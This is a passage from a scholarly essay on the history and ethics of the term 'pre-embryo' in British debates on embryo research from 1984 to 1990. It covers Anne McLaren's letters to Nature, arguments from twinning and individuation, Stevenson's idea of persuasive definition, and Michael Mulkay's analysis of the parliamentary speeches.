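Scientists had begun to lobby Parliament before the VLA adopted the word. In 1984 Braude and two Cambridge colleagues, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt, had started a five-year programme of research on human and animal embryos, funded by the Medical Research Council. A ban would have stopped much of it. According to Theodosiou and Johnson (the same Martin Johnson), the three wrote to MPs and newspapers in November and December 1984. In January 1985 they organised a meeting in the House of Commons, and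 they joined forces with the Birth Control Campaign, which had good political contacts. After the February vote they asked the Council for more help, and it assigned a member of staff to the lobbying.

By then the group included McLaren and Macnaughton, so some of the people setting up a licensing body were also campaigning for the research it would license. By November 1985 the group had become a formal organisation called Progress. Its successor, Progress Educational Trust, describes McLaren as a major source of scientific and medical information for peers, MPs and the public.

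Bigg's *Anne McLaren and the Human Embryo Research Debates in Britain, 1982–1990* found that the research lobby called the subject of its experiments a "pre-embryo". But the lobby group Progress also relied on other arguments. Its January 1988 briefing to every MP gave five lines to IVF treatment and 28 to preventing handicap.

Scientists also used the word among themselves. In November 1985 McLaren organised a meeting on embryo research at the Ciba Foundation, a scientific charity in London, where supporters of the word said it made discussion clearer. When someone suggested the change was a cosmetic trick, McLaren said, "We are not talking about cosmetics but about clarity". She said scientists were using "embryo" in two senses and could not go on doing so.

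The VLA published its first annual report in April 1986, with a note by the psychologist Penelope Leach explaining the new word "pre-embryo". In a brief response, a health minister said his department had "noted with interest" the report (Hansard, 1986).

### McLaren's letter to *Nature*

David Davies, another former member of the Warnock committee, made one of the first public objections in a letter to *Nature* in early 1986. He pointed out that the committee had not used the word in its discussions. He accepted that scientists had good reason to complain when hostile Bills called embryos "unborn children". But he thought that those who introduced "pre-embryo" knew how contentious the research was, and that they were "manipulating words to polarise an ethical discussion". If nobody had objected to the research, he wrote, few people would have minded the change of name.

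McLaren's answer appeared on 17 April. As the only embryologist on the committee, she wrote, "I was wrong in not insisting on a logical and unambiguous term". She had missed the first meeting, when members decided to use "embryo" for every stage from fertilisation onwards, but she did not offer that as an excuse. She gave two reasons for changing the word:

- "Embryo" was ambiguous, because scientists used it both for everything that develops from the egg and for the small part of it that becomes the fetus.
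- Traditionally, she argued, the embryo was "the entity that is formed only at the primitive streak stage". It followed that no embryo existed in the first two weeks.

The first reason is well supported, since the Warnock committee's papers had mixed the two meanings. The appeal to tradition is weaker. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor found that "preimplantation embryo" was already in common use before Grobstein's article, and McLaren herself had written about the "early embryo" in 1984. McLaren could also have removed the ambiguity by keeping "embryo" for the whole and "embryo proper" for the part, as the Warnock report did. Instead she used "embryo" for the part and a new word for the whole.

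J. A. Kiernan, another correspondent, conceded that the new word might be scientifically precise, but argued that nobody should use it to suggest that the cells were "anything less than a young feto-placental unit".

### The *Spectator* and *Nature* editorials

The Spectator (1986) published an editorial on 3 May about the VLA's first report, which it said marked "the official acceptance" of the word "pre-embryo". The editorial quoted McLaren's letter and remarked that distinguished embryologists who had spent their lives calling the product of conception an embryo were suddenly said to have been mistaken. It did not doubt that scientists sincerely believed in the new term, but called the term "thoroughly dishonest" to the extent that they intended it to hide the continuous development of human life from conception.

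The accusation therefore depended on what the scientists intended. The Spectator raised it that week because another MP, Ken Hargreaves, was about to seek a second reading for a Bill much like Powell's, and the magazine wanted the government to give Parliament enough time to debate it. It also feared that experiments would become accepted while the government put off making a law. In October a speaker in the Commons debate on such a Bill called "pre-embryo" a "humpty dumpty word", after the Lewis Carroll character who makes words mean whatever he likes.

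*Nature*'s criticism in 1987 was more awkward for the scientists, because the journal was on their side. It had urged the Warnock committee to look favourably on embryo research, and in 1985 it had advised researchers on how to help defeat Powell's Bill. Its 1987 editorial, which First Things reproduces at length, suggested that the government might ban the word "pre-embryo". It called the usage "a cop-out", a way of pretending that a new name could end a public conflict. It argued that a fertilised human egg deserved to be called an embryo as much as a fertilised frog's egg did.

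*Nature* thought the real question was when a developing embryo becomes entitled to the legal respect owed to people. It added that even supporters of more IVF would have to admit the Vatican was more consistent about the name. The journal could support research and still reject the word "pre-embryo" because it did not think the case for research depended on denying that the subject was an embryo.

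McLaren replied in *Nature* the same year. She wrote that when the embryo first appears, it makes up less than one per cent of the tissue that has come from the fertilised egg. The rest has gone to form the placenta and other structures that feed and protect the embryo. Calling the earlier stages embryos, she argued, was therefore no more appropriate than calling them placentae. Her reply defended the word's accuracy but did not address *Nature*'s main complaint, that people would still have to decide how to treat what the more accurate name referred to.

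### Consent forms and Lord Kennet's question

The word also reached patients. Couples who wanted to give their spare embryos to research had to sign a consent form, and the Interim Licensing Authority's suggested wording for it included "pre-embryo". The word had a more personal effect here than in a scientific paper, because the people reading it were deciding what would happen to their own embryos.

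On 17 July 1990 Lord Kennet asked the government whether it was content with this. He said that the Department of Health, the Medical Research Council and the Warnock committee had "all avoided its use" (Hansard, 1990). Baroness Hooper, the health minister in the Lords, replied only that the wording was for the Authority to decide. She neither confirmed nor disputed his claim about the three bodies.

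The Medical Research Council is the surprising name on Kennet's list, since it had helped to found the Authority and had published its first report. If he was right, the Council was careful not to use a word it had officially helped to sponsor, perhaps partly because it had decided in November 1984 to keep a low profile in the public argument over embryo research.

### What is known about motive

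In late 1989 the pathologist Michael Jarmulowicz accused both the VLA and the American Fertility Society of "linguistic engineering" to make embryo research more acceptable to the public. A 1988 letter in *Nature* had called "pre-embryo" a "lawyer's stratagem" for avoiding restrictions on research in Britain. The letter's charge is hard to defend, because the VLA could not change what Parliament meant by "embryo" in a statute and could only hope to influence the people who would write or vote on one.

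McCormick (1991), in *Who or What is the Preembryo?*, denied the charge on behalf of the American committee but said he could not speak for the VLA. He wrote that he had taken part in the discussion and that it "was not tied to embryo research or moral issues". He said the committee chose the word because the earliest stages of development mostly produce the tissue that will become the placenta. Grobstein had given the same explanation in 1988.

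Their testimony deserves some weight, since both men were there. But elsewhere in the same report, the committee used the word in a moral claim, stating that a preembryo deserves more respect than human tissue but less than a person. McCormick himself later argued that an embryo which can only become one individual has a different moral status from a preembryo.

The British evidence for a political motive is mostly circumstantial. The VLA's founders wanted to protect research from a hostile Parliament, and some of them were lobbying MPs. The word appeared in the guidelines four months after the vote on Powell's Bill. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor conclude from this timing that scientists invented the concept to avoid the ethical problem, but they cite no letter or minute in which anyone proposes the word for that purpose. The distinction behind the word was also at least two years old by then.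 The political crisis therefore explains why scientists began to promote the word in 1985 better than it explains where the idea came from.

McLaren could have sincerely thought "pre-embryo" was the better term and also seen that it would help save the research. *'Pre-embryos' revisited* (Bigg, 2017), a project summary, proposed to study how she used the scientific concept as "a rhetorical device". Bigg's finished thesis describes her as deliberately combining biological, legal, clinical and emotional arguments to build agreement. Several of McLaren's former collaborators, however, later told Bigg that they had simply passed on the biological facts.

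## Whether the biology supports the division, and what would follow

The usual case for treating the first two weeks differently rests on individuation, the point after which an embryo can no longer become twins. Anne McLaren, Clifford Grobstein and Richard McCormick each used parts of the argument. In full, it has five steps:

1. Most of the cells in the early embryo go on to form the placenta and membranes, not the fetus.
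2. Until about day fourteen, the embryo can still split into twins.
3. Therefore no individual human being exists before then.
4. Something that is not an individual human being does not have the moral claims of one.
5. Therefore research on it is permissible.

Embryologists can check the claims about cells and twins. Whether an individual exists also depends on what "individual" means, which no experiment will settle. The claim about what an individual is owed is a moral judgement.

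### Most early cells do not form the fetus

The claim about cells is correct. McLaren put the part that becomes the fetus at less than one per cent of the tissue when it first appears. The American Fertility Society's ethics committee also relied on the order of events, arguing that the outer cells, which interact with the mother's body, specialise first and that the embryo itself comes later. Kischer quotes the passage in an article for the anti-abortion paper *NRL News*, and EWTN has put the article online.

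The philosophers Damschen, Gómez-Lobo and Schönecker (2006) reply in *Sixteen Days?* that the outer cells are part of the organism too. One boundary encloses all of a blastocyst's cells, and anyone can count the blastocysts in a dish. On this view, the embryo is the whole blastocyst, and it builds its support system first. But they admit that the split between the two groups of cells is "a serious problem" for anyone who sees the early embryo as one individual, and they set the problem aside.

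Kischer's main objection is that development is continuous. He thinks each stage gets its significance from the one before, so no stage matters more than another. The cells of the fetus do descend without a break from the fertilised egg, but gradual changes can still add up to a large difference. A child becomes an adult gradually, and the law still treats the two differently. The continuity argument is also awkward for anyone who wants protection to start at fertilisation, because fertilisation is itself a process that lasts many hours.

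The cell biology can be described without the word "pre-embryo". In *Before I Was an Embryo, I Was a Pre-Embryo*, Jones and Telfer (1995) proposed "embryo-placenta" and "embryo-fetus" instead. They considered these terms biological and free of the suggestion of lower moral value that some people hear in "pre-embryo". Both terms keep the word "embryo", so they distinguish the two kinds of tissue without implying that the embryo does not yet exist.

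### Twinning until about day fourteen

The fourteen-day limit on twinning is less certain than people assumed in the 1980s. *Twinning and Individuation* (O'Keeffe and Mendz, 2025) traces it to a model that the embryologist George Corner published in 1955. Corner wanted to explain why some identical twins share a placenta, or an amnion, and others do not. He proposed that an embryo could split when the fertilised egg first divides, when the inner cell mass divides between about days four and seven, or at about day fifteen, when two rudiments form instead of one. The later the split, the more membranes the twins would share. Other writers then stated as fact that twinning is possible until day fourteen, but O'Keeffe and Mendz found that these writers offered no new evidence.

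Some of these writers also claimed that every cell of a two-week embryo could grow into a complete human being, a capacity called totipotency. This is almost certainly wrong. O'Keeffe and Mendz describe an experiment in which researchers took a single cell from each of 28 human embryos on day three. Fifteen of the cells produced only placenta-forming tissue, and the rest stopped growing earlier. In another experiment, most single cells from four-cell embryos formed small blastocysts with an inner cell mass. Nobody has transferred such a cell to a womb to see whether a child would result. However, a group of cells could break away and carry on developing, so twinning does not require one cell to start again from the beginning. This evidence therefore does not refute Corner's original model, as O'Keeffe and Mendz accept.

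Their better evidence concerns the membranes. According to the model, conjoined twins come from the latest splits and should share an amnion, yet doctors have reported several pairs with two amnions. At one large IVF centre, nearly 95 per cent of identical twins shared a placenta but not an amnion, compared with about 70 per cent of those conceived naturally. This suggests that something besides timing affects the membranes. O'Keeffe and Mendz propose that identical twins may instead separate at the first cell division, though they call this a hypothesis. The exceptions make membranes an unreliable way to date a split, but they do not show that late splits never happen.

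If twins do separate on the first day, anyone who relies on individuation would have to accept that individuals exist almost from the start, and research up to day fourteen would need another defence. But O'Keeffe and Mendz overstate Corner's influence on the law when they describe the fourteen-day limit as founded on his model. The minutes of the Warnock committee's decision, as Franklin quotes them, do not mention twins.

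### Whether something that can divide is already one individual

Even if an embryo can split until day fourteen, it could still be one individual before then. An amoeba can divide in two, but it is one individual until it does.

Twinning does prove the narrower point that an embryo cannot be the same individual as both of the twins it becomes. If embryo E were the same individual as both twins, A and B, then A and B would be the same individual as each other. Either E survives as one of the twins, which philosophers call budding, or E ceases to exist and two new individuals replace it, which they call fission. In both cases, E could have been an individual before it split. This reasoning also applies only to embryos that split, and Damschen and colleagues put the natural rate of identical twinning at no more than 0.25 per cent.

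In *Sixteen Days*, Smith and Brogaard (2003) argue more carefully that no individual exists at first. They list ten conditions for being an organism. Six apply to any separate physical object, such as having a complete boundary and remaining the same thing while it changes. The other four concern self-maintenance. An organism needs an outer covering, internal processes that stay within a survivable range, protection from outside influences that would upset those processes, and mechanisms for restoring its balance and repairing damage. Smith and Brogaard argue that the embryo does not meet all of these conditions until about day sixteen. Before that, they think, it is a cluster of cells that divide independently inside a common coat.

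Damschen and colleagues dispute the biology. They cite mouse research suggesting that the cells communicate from the beginning. They also point out that removing a cell for genetic testing does not seem to harm an embryo, which looks like the self-repair that Smith and Brogaard require. They regard the coat as the embryo's outer covering. That can be true only for the first week, because the blastocyst then hatches from it, but by then a layer of the embryo's own cells encloses the rest. George and Lee (2006), in *The First Fourteen Days of Human Life*, likewise hold that the embryological evidence contradicts any claim that a human being begins only at implantation or when twinning is no longer possible.

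Smith and Brogaard add an eleventh condition to deal with twins, that a human individual cannot divide into two others. Damschen and colleagues object that the condition assumes what it is supposed to prove. The fact that adults cannot divide does not show that no human individual can. A very young organism may need flexible cells and lose that flexibility once it has taken shape. The objection succeeds against the argument from twinning, but it leaves open the better question of whether the early cells are organised enough to count as one organism.

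The answer also depends heavily on which conditions a philosopher starts with. Kingma (2018), in *Nine Months*, argues that Smith and Brogaard's own commitments imply that a human organism begins about nine months after conception. The dispute is over whether a fetus is part of the mother's body.

People who date the individual from fertilisation also face a difficulty. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* notes that two embryos can combine and develop into a single child until the primitive streak forms. If each was already a human being, at least one ceased to exist without leaving a body. That would be strange but possible, since one embryo might have absorbed the other.

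### Potential and other grounds for moral claims

Even if no individual exists before day fourteen, the embryo might still matter morally. Three members of the Warnock committee opposed all research because of what the embryo could become. *The Potential of the Human Embryo* (2007) distinguishes two levels of potential. An infant has the potential to develop into a person with a person's abilities, while an embryo has the potential to become an infant. The embryo's potential counts like the infant's only if the change from embryo to infant is active (roughly, the embryo develops through its own powers), morally relevant and identity-preserving.

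Because of the condition about identity, the argument from potential does not avoid the dispute about twins. It needs the early embryo to be an individual, or at least continuous with one in a way that matters. If nothing in the dish on day five is the same individual as the later infant, then the embryo can give rise to an infant without becoming one. Its potential would then be more like that of an egg and a sperm, which the three dissenters did not think worth protecting.

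Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, argue that a research embryo has no potential to become a person because scientists are going to destroy it anyway. This may persuade people who already accept embryo research, the only people Appleby and Bredenoord say they are addressing. It cannot persuade the dissenters, who objected to the decision that took away the embryo's potential.

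Others think individuality was never the issue. A laboratory mouse is an individual, and the law allows scientists to experiment on it. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (Chan, 2018) describes the range of views. Some people give an embryo full moral status simply because it is a human life. Others base moral status on capacities that no early embryo has, so they would permit research before day fourteen even if the embryo had been an individual since fertilisation. Still others think an embryo deserves some respect as a symbol of the beginning of human life, or because of its value to other people. A cluster of cells could deserve that kind of respect without being an individual.

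Smith and Brogaard write that no ethical conclusion follows directly from an account of when a human being begins, because such an account does not determine when that being acquires rights.

The last step of the argument has a gap too. If the embryo lacks an individual's moral claims, research on it does not violate such claims, but it might be wrong for another reason. To conclude that the research is permissible, its supporters need to add the premise that no other objection outweighs the benefits.

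Mary Warnock offered a defence of this kind in 1987 that did not depend on twins. David Albert Jones, in *The “special status” of the human embryo in the United Kingdom*, quotes her view that destroying an embryo does it no harm and can only offend other people's moral feelings. She weighed that offence against the benefits of research. The philosopher John Harris replied that some outrage is mere prejudice and deserves no weight. Jones objects that Warnock left out the embryo, since opponents of the research are worried about the embryo and not about their own feelings.

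### The gradualist view

Gradualists think that an embryo starts with little or no moral status and gains more as it develops. Chan finds this plausible and close to most people's intuitions, but points out that somebody still has to decide when research should stop. An old precedent is the view of Thomas Aquinas, who, according to *The ethics of human-embryoids model*, held that killing a fetus was homicide only after a rational soul had animated it. In a recent version, from Suffield's (2020) doctoral thesis at Keele University, four criteria together confer a minimal moral status before the fetus can feel anything.

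A gradualist can accept most of the objections to the individuation argument. Even if development is continuous, the embryo is one organism from the start, and the date for twinning is wrong, an older embryo could still deserve more protection, and scientists could still need better reasons to use it. The law needs a particular day, but that day can be a convention, like a speed limit.

David Albert Jones doubts that this view explains British law. He asks why research must stop at fourteen days when abortion is legal up to 24 weeks, and why the penalty for breaking the limit does not rise with the age of the embryo. Abortion law can reasonably set a later limit because pregnancy involves a woman's body and interests, which research on an embryo in a dish does not. The fixed penalty is harder to explain, except as a convenience. He also complains, fairly, that nobody has worked out the intermediate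 status in enough detail to guide decisions. Gradualism can justify having a limit, but it gives little help in choosing between fourteen days and ten or twenty.

Official bodies could agree on a limit without settling which feature changes an embryo's moral status. Aach, Lunshof and colleagues (2017), in *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features*, observe that these bodies needed to agree only on the earliest feature that might do so. An American panel in 1994 discussed later features, including brain activity, human form and the ability to survive outside the womb. People who think any of these is decisive can accept a limit at day fourteen, but people who think fertilisation is decisive cannot.

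### Persuasive definition

The philosopher Charles Stevenson published "Persuasive Definitions" in *Mind* in 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. Stevenson noticed that many familiar words both describe something and express approval or disapproval of it. A persuasive definition changes what the word describes but keeps the approval or disapproval, so people transfer their attitude to whatever the word now describes.

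ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* discusses Stevenson's own example, in which two people disagree about whether a friend is cultured. One says he isn't, because he has had little education and knows few books. The other says he is far more cultured than many educated people, because he is imaginative, sensitive and original. Both admire culture, so if the critic accepts the new meaning, he will think better of the friend, perhaps without learning anything new about him. ICAR adds that the critic is also using a definition to influence someone, and that his definition isn't neutral just because it is the traditional one.

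Philosophers disagree about whether persuasive definition is dishonest. Pruś and Aberdein (2022), in *Is Every Definition Persuasive?*, quote Richard Robinson, who called it "at best a mistake and at worst a lie". Robinson objected that people change their values while believing they are only correcting their facts. Pruś and Aberdein are more tolerant. They think a definition used in a dispute is an argument like any other, and that whoever proposes it must give good reasons for replacing the existing meaning. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, says more specifically that the speaker should explain why the new meaning belongs to the old word and not to a new one.

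The persuasive definition, in Stevenson's sense, was the narrower meaning of "embryo" that came with the term "pre-embryo" and excluded the first two weeks. "Pre-embryo" itself doesn't qualify, because it was a new word with no established emotional meaning. Pruś and Aberdein's classification groups a change of term with euphemism and similar devices. Narrowing "embryo" meant that a word that made people protective no longer applied to the earliest stage, whereas in the example about culture, the new meaning makes an admired word apply to the friend.

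McLaren partly meets Aberdein's requirement. She explained the change openly in her letters to *Nature*, but not why the old word, "embryo", should now refer only to the small part. A patient who read "pre-embryo" on a consent form without having seen those letters would have found the term harder to question.

The other side did something similar when it called a two-day-old embryo an "unborn child", which stretches the word "child" while keeping all the feelings that go with it. The Warnock committee's phrase "special status" may be another example, though it was not a new name. David Albert Jones, who openly favours more protection for embryos, argues that the phrase reassured the public while placing almost no restriction on research. Warnock later regretted that the report had spoken of respect for the embryo, because "you cannot respectfully pour something down the sink".

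### Where the value enters

The move from biology to ethics is easier to see in stages:

1. Embryologists distinguish everything that develops from the fertilised egg from the small part that becomes the fetus. This is a fact about development.
2. Some scientists decide to use "embryo" only for the small part. This is a choice of words.
3. Many people already believe that it is wrong to experiment on embryos, or that it needs a special justification. They formed this belief when "embryo" meant the whole.
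4. They apply the same belief to the new meaning, and conclude that research in the first two weeks needs no special justification.

The last step of the argument depends on the value judgment that the reason for protecting embryos only ever applied to the part that becomes the fetus. That judgment may be right, but renaming the whole gives no evidence for it. There is also a simpler mistake in the reasoning. Even if experiments on embryos are wrong, it does not follow that experiments on everything else are acceptable.

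A legislature can adopt the term "pre-embryo" without narrowing the meaning of "embryo". Piciocchi and Martinelli report that a Spanish law of 2006 defines a *preembrión* as an embryo in the laboratory up to fourteen days after fertilisation. Under that definition, a pre-embryo is still an embryo, so rules about embryos still apply to it.

The American Fertility Society's committee said that its definition was "not intended to imply a moral evaluation of the preembryo". This is a fair description of the definition taken alone, which specifies when a stage begins and ends, not how to treat it. But regardless of what the committee intended, a reader could still apply an old rule about embryos only to those that fit the new, narrower meaning. To prevent that, the committee would have had to add that people still owed preembryos whatever they had owed embryos before, until someone gave a reason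 to think otherwise.

A value may also have influenced the choice of boundary. The committee ended the stage at the primitive streak partly because the embryonic disc is then committed to forming a single being. An anatomist with no interest in ethics could have chosen implantation or the formation of the inner cell mass. The moment when an embryo becomes a single being stands out mainly to people who already think individuals matter. Kischer says that Grobstein worked on mice and chicks but used "preembryo" only for humans. If so, that is odd, because mice and chicks also form a primitive streak. Grobstein also used the term "pre-human" and compared the early embryo's moral status to that of cells and tissues. Piciocchi and Martinelli read this as an attempt to support a moral position with biology.

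### Restating the argument without the word

To check whether an argument depends on a word like "pre-embryo", a reader can replace the word with a description that both sides accept, such as "what develops from a fertilised human egg in its first fourteen days", and see whether the reasons still support the conclusion. If they do not, the argument is missing a premise, which can then be stated and judged separately. An argument that passes this test does not depend on the word, though it may still be a bad argument.

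| Argument as people might put it | The same argument restated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research on pre-embryos is acceptable because they are not embryos. | Research in the first fourteen days is acceptable because the part that becomes the fetus has not yet appeared. | Fails. It gives no reason why the appearance of that part should matter. |
| A pre-embryo is not yet an individual, so it has no individual's claims. | What develops in the first fourteen days can still become twins, so it has no individual's claims. | Survives as an argument, but it needs two disputed premises: that something able to divide is not one individual, and that only individuals have such claims. |
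| Research on pre-embryos could relieve infertility, and it harms no one. | Research in the first fourteen days could relieve infertility, and it harms no one. | Survives unchanged. The dispute is over whether destroying an embryo harms it. |
| It is wrong to experiment on unborn children. | It is wrong to experiment on what develops in the first fourteen days. | Fails until someone adds a reason, such as the embryo's potential. |

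The Warnock committee and *Nature* had both supported the research without relying on the new word.

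## Mulkay's analysis of the parliamentary debates, 1984 to 1990

In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by more than three to one for a Bill to ban research on human embryos, but in April 1990 it rejected a ban by almost two to one. Michael Mulkay, of the University of York, studied what people said about the research in Parliament and in the newspapers during those years. He published eleven papers on the subject between 1991 and 1996, and a book in 1997. "The Triumph of the Pre-Embryo" is the paper about the term "pre-embryo".

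### Mulkay's sources and method

Mulkay studied speeches and articles as things that people construct. He looked at what a speaker calls something, which facts the speaker selects, what story connects them, and what conclusion the story supports. Mulkay (1996), in *Frankenstein and the Debate over Embryo Research*, lists two collections of material:

- **Parliament:** ten debates, five in each House, from October 1984 to April 1990. Embryo research was the main subject of each.
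- **The press:** 85 articles, editorials and features from December 1989 to May 1990, while the government's Bill was going through Parliament. A commercial firm found them by scanning all the national newspapers, some leading provincial ones and popular journals.

Mulkay got the press collection from Alan Handyside of Hammersmith Hospital, who worked on embryo testing and so had an interest in the outcome. But the firm that compiled it had scanned every national paper, which left little room for a biased selection. The list of debates omits a short one from October 1986, in which an MP directly attacked the word "pre-embryo".

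This method can show what people said and what they were trying to achieve by saying it, but not what they believed. Mulkay worked only from documents, and the reviewer Jon Turney, in Times Higher Education's *Fertile ground for debate* (1997), thought a few interviews would have helped. The reliance on documents may be why Mulkay left open whether "pre-embryo" convinced people or let them say what they already thought, since a printed speech would look the same in both cases.

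### The embryo in the debates of 1984

When the Commons debated the Warnock report on 23 November 1984, most speakers firmly opposed embryo research, as most had in the Lords three weeks earlier. Theodosiou and Johnson quote the Marquess of Reading, who told the Lords that the moral validity of research depended on the "nature of the human embryo itself". Lord Rawlinson called the report "defective" because it did not deal with the basic moral principle. The Earl of Halsbury, like many others, borrowed from the argument against abortion and spoke of "murder in a moral sense".

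Members of the public sent petitions in similar terms. Hansard (1984), the official record of debates, includes several from the day of the Commons debate. The petitioners wanted Parliament to ban the buying, selling or discarding of human embryos, and any experiment on them except for the benefit of the embryo concerned. In another petition, which Hansard (1985) prints under the date of the vote on Enoch Powell's Bill, the petitioners referred to the embryo as "his/her" and wrote of its "human dignity and right to life". They also quoted with approval the Warnock committee's view that the law should protect the embryo.

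The petitioners could quote the committee because both used "embryo" for everything from fertilisation onwards. Opponents of research could also accept the committee's "special status" for embryos and ask why anyone should be allowed to destroy one.

First Things reports that 51 per cent of Labour MPs and 88 per cent of Conservative MPs voted for a total prohibition in 1984. This can't be right as it stands, because Parliament did not vote on a ban that year. The figures can't be shares of all the MPs in each party either. The 1983 election returned 397 Conservatives and 209 Labour MPs, so the percentages would mean more than 450 votes for prohibition, and Powell's Bill received 238. The figures are also unlikely to be shares of the MPs who spoke, because 51 per cent would require at least 35 Labour speakers, too many for a one-day debate.

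They are most likely percentages of the MPs who voted on Powell's Bill in February 1985. The Bill won 78 per cent of the votes, and the two figures combine to give about that result if Conservatives cast three-quarters of the votes. On that reading, Labour was evenly divided from the beginning, and most of the early support for a ban came from Conservatives. More than half of all MPs did not vote.

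### The argument of "The Triumph of the Pre-Embryo"

The passages of Mulkay's paper that First Things quotes, read together with the debates, suggest an argument in four steps:

1. The Warnock committee recommended research on embryos, and Parliament debated it in those terms. Many members thought an embryo was a human being at an early stage, so they saw the proposal as permission to experiment on human beings.
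2. Then came McLaren's 1986 letter to *Nature*. In Mulkay's summary, she held that only "a mass of cells generated by the fertilized egg" exists for the first two weeks, and that individual development begins later.
3. "Pre-embryo", the name for this earlier stage, spread among people who wanted the research to continue.
4. They could now say that scientists were not experimenting on human beings. The research used "an unformed, albeit human, bio mass".

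The last step dealt with the moral problem. In 1984 opponents argued that it is wrong to experiment on human beings for the good of others, and that an embryo is a human being. A supporter who accepted both premises had to argue that the benefits justified the wrong, which is hard to say in public. With the word "pre-embryo", a supporter could agree that experiments on human beings are wrong but deny that research on pre-embryos was such an experiment. Supporters who used the phrase "albeit human" still accepted that the cells were biologically human.

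Mulkay's two possibilities would produce different evidence. If the word "pre-embryo" convinced people, some of those who used it should have changed sides. If it gave people a way to express a view they already held, most of its users should have supported research before they heard it.

### Ken Hargreaves and Peter Thurnham, October 1986

Powell, the Conservative MP Ken Hargreaves and the Duke of Norfolk each tried to ban embryo research with a private member's Bill, which an individual member introduces without the government's backing. Such a Bill gets little time for debate, so a few determined opponents can stop it even when most members support it, as they did with Powell's in 1985. Hargreaves introduced much the same Bill in 1986 but could not get a debate. In October he used another procedure, which gave him ten minutes to ask the House for leave to bring in a Bill, followed by a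 short reply and a vote. It was too late in the parliamentary year for the Bill to become law, but Hargreaves wanted to show that most MPs still supported him.

In his speech, which Hansard gives in full, Hargreaves said that scientists had failed to persuade the public and had "now resorted to the invention of a new word". He described a pre-embryo as a human who has not yet implanted in the womb. That definition ends the stage about a week earlier than the VLA's. He also complained that the Medical Research Council used the word "persistently" to lower the embryo's status in the public mind. Lord Kennet later said the opposite about the Council, and Hargreaves may have been thinking of the VLA.

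He was also careless about the Warnock committee, claiming that all its members had favoured experiments on embryos from the outset, although three had dissented from any such research. He made better use of the committee's admission that development is continuous, quoting it to support treating the embryo as human from fertilisation.

Peter Thurnham, the Conservative who replied for the research lobby, spoke of "human embryo research" and neither used nor defended the word "pre-embryo". He explained what the research was for, saying that one child in fifty was born with a congenital handicap and that only about one IVF attempt in five succeeded. He said he was speaking for people who suffered from infertility or inherited disease, and for severely handicapped children whose parents could not look after them. He added that the VLA had visited 24 IVF centres and that the Prime Minister had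 praised its work.

Hargreaves won by 229 votes to 129. Most of the MPs who voted still wanted a ban, although the VLA had been using "pre-embryo" for more than a year. But the side supporting research got nearly twice as many votes as in 1985, and its spokesman had not mentioned pre-embryos.

### Lord Ennals, January 1988

In a White Paper in November 1987, the government said it would offer Parliament a choice between two clauses, one allowing research under licence and the other banning it, and give members a free vote. When the Lords debated this on 15 January 1988, the minister, Lord Skelmersdale, described what would be regulated as fertilised eggs, "in other words, embryos".

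Lord Ennals, who spoke next for the Labour opposition, used the new vocabulary consistently, and "pre-embryo" appears ten times in the text of his speech in Hansard (1988). He began with the benefits, saying that scientists could find better ways to freeze "eggs and pre-embryos" and could test pre-embryos so that doctors did not transfer any with a serious genetic disease. Scientists might also learn how to prevent some miscarriages or develop a contraceptive vaccine.

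He then turned to the claim that a pre-embryo deserves the same protection as a fetus or a person, and gave four reasons for rejecting it:

- It is smaller than the point of a pin.
- Only a small proportion of its cells go on to form "the actual embryo", which embryologists can first distinguish at about 14 to 16 days.
- More than half of all pre-embryos die naturally or fail to implant.
- Nobody can say whether any part of a particular pre-embryo will become a fetus, or which part.

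Ennals therefore found it hard to accept that the research involved "a child or yet with an embryo that could become a child". This is the argument Mulkay described, which reserves "embryo" for what appears after two weeks. By that definition nobody was proposing experiments on embryos, so Ennals never had to say that such experiments were acceptable.

But he reminded the House that he had found the Warnock report's arguments persuasive in October 1984, before the VLA existed, and said he had not changed his views since. He used "pre-embryo" to express a conviction he already had. At least some of his reasons also hold without the word, since a fertilised egg is just as small, and just as likely to die, if it is called an embryo.

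The mood of the Lords had changed a great deal since 1984. At the end of the debate the minister counted only four of the 21 speakers as firmly against research.

### The Duke of Norfolk, March 1989

One of those four was the Duke of Norfolk, the leading Catholic layman in Britain. On 8 March 1989 he introduced a Bill in the Lords that closely followed Powell's. It allowed a laboratory to create an embryo only so that a particular woman could have a child. Clinics could freeze spare embryos for her or let them die, but nobody could experiment on them. Lord Meston, an opponent of the Bill, warned that a scientist who broke it could go to prison for two years.

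Norfolk believed that human life starts at fertilisation and includes the pre-embryo, a category he called "a false division of the early embryonic life" (Hansard, 1989). He called embryos "our unborn brothers and sisters" and said that someone had invented the word "pre-embryo" to make their exploitation look respectable to a public that found it repugnant.

That phrase relies on wording to persuade people as much as "pre-embryo" does. It gives no reason to believe that the embryo is a brother or sister, yet anyone who accepts that hardly needs a further argument against experimenting on it. Meston said "early embryo" and "collection of cells" instead. He thought that people would never agree on the embryo's status and that Parliament should therefore weigh the benefits of research.

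### Supporters who avoided the word in 1990

By the time of the decisive votes, some leading supporters of research were avoiding the term "pre-embryo". On 8 February 1990, when the Lords considered Norfolk's amendment to remove the clause allowing research, the Archbishop of York told them, "We have reacted against the word" (Hansard, 1990). He preferred "conceptus" as a neutral name for the result of fertilisation up to implantation, and joked that it buried the idea in the obscurity of Latin.

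He was unusually careful about other words as well. He said that "human" only describes a hair the police find at a crime scene, but that calling someone human also makes a judgement about that person's value. He thought the first meaning applied to a conceptus from the start and the second came to apply gradually, as the conceptus developed the features of a person. He made the same point about "being", which can mean something that exists or someone with a life of their own. Charles Stevenson had based his account of persuasive definition on words that both describe and evaluate.

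The Archbishop did rely on biology at one point, when he said that the cells have an identity only once the primitive streak appears, and that until then one cannot say they will develop into a person. Lord Rawlinson had already challenged this use of day fourteen by asking, "Fourteen days after what?" and answering that it was fourteen days into life. The two men could have agreed on every fact about the streak and still disagreed, because Rawlinson thought that what mattered had already begun.

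Kenneth Clarke, the Secretary of State for Health, opened the Commons debate on 23 April. The government took no side, but Clarke gave his own opinion. According to Hansard, he could not accept that "the early embryo is a human personality", entitled to the protection of the criminal law. He mentioned its tiny size, the possibility of its becoming more than one person, and the large proportion of embryos that die naturally. Ennals had given similar reasons, but Clarke said "embryo" throughout. Clarke had also voted against Hargreaves in 1986, so he too had supported research for some time.

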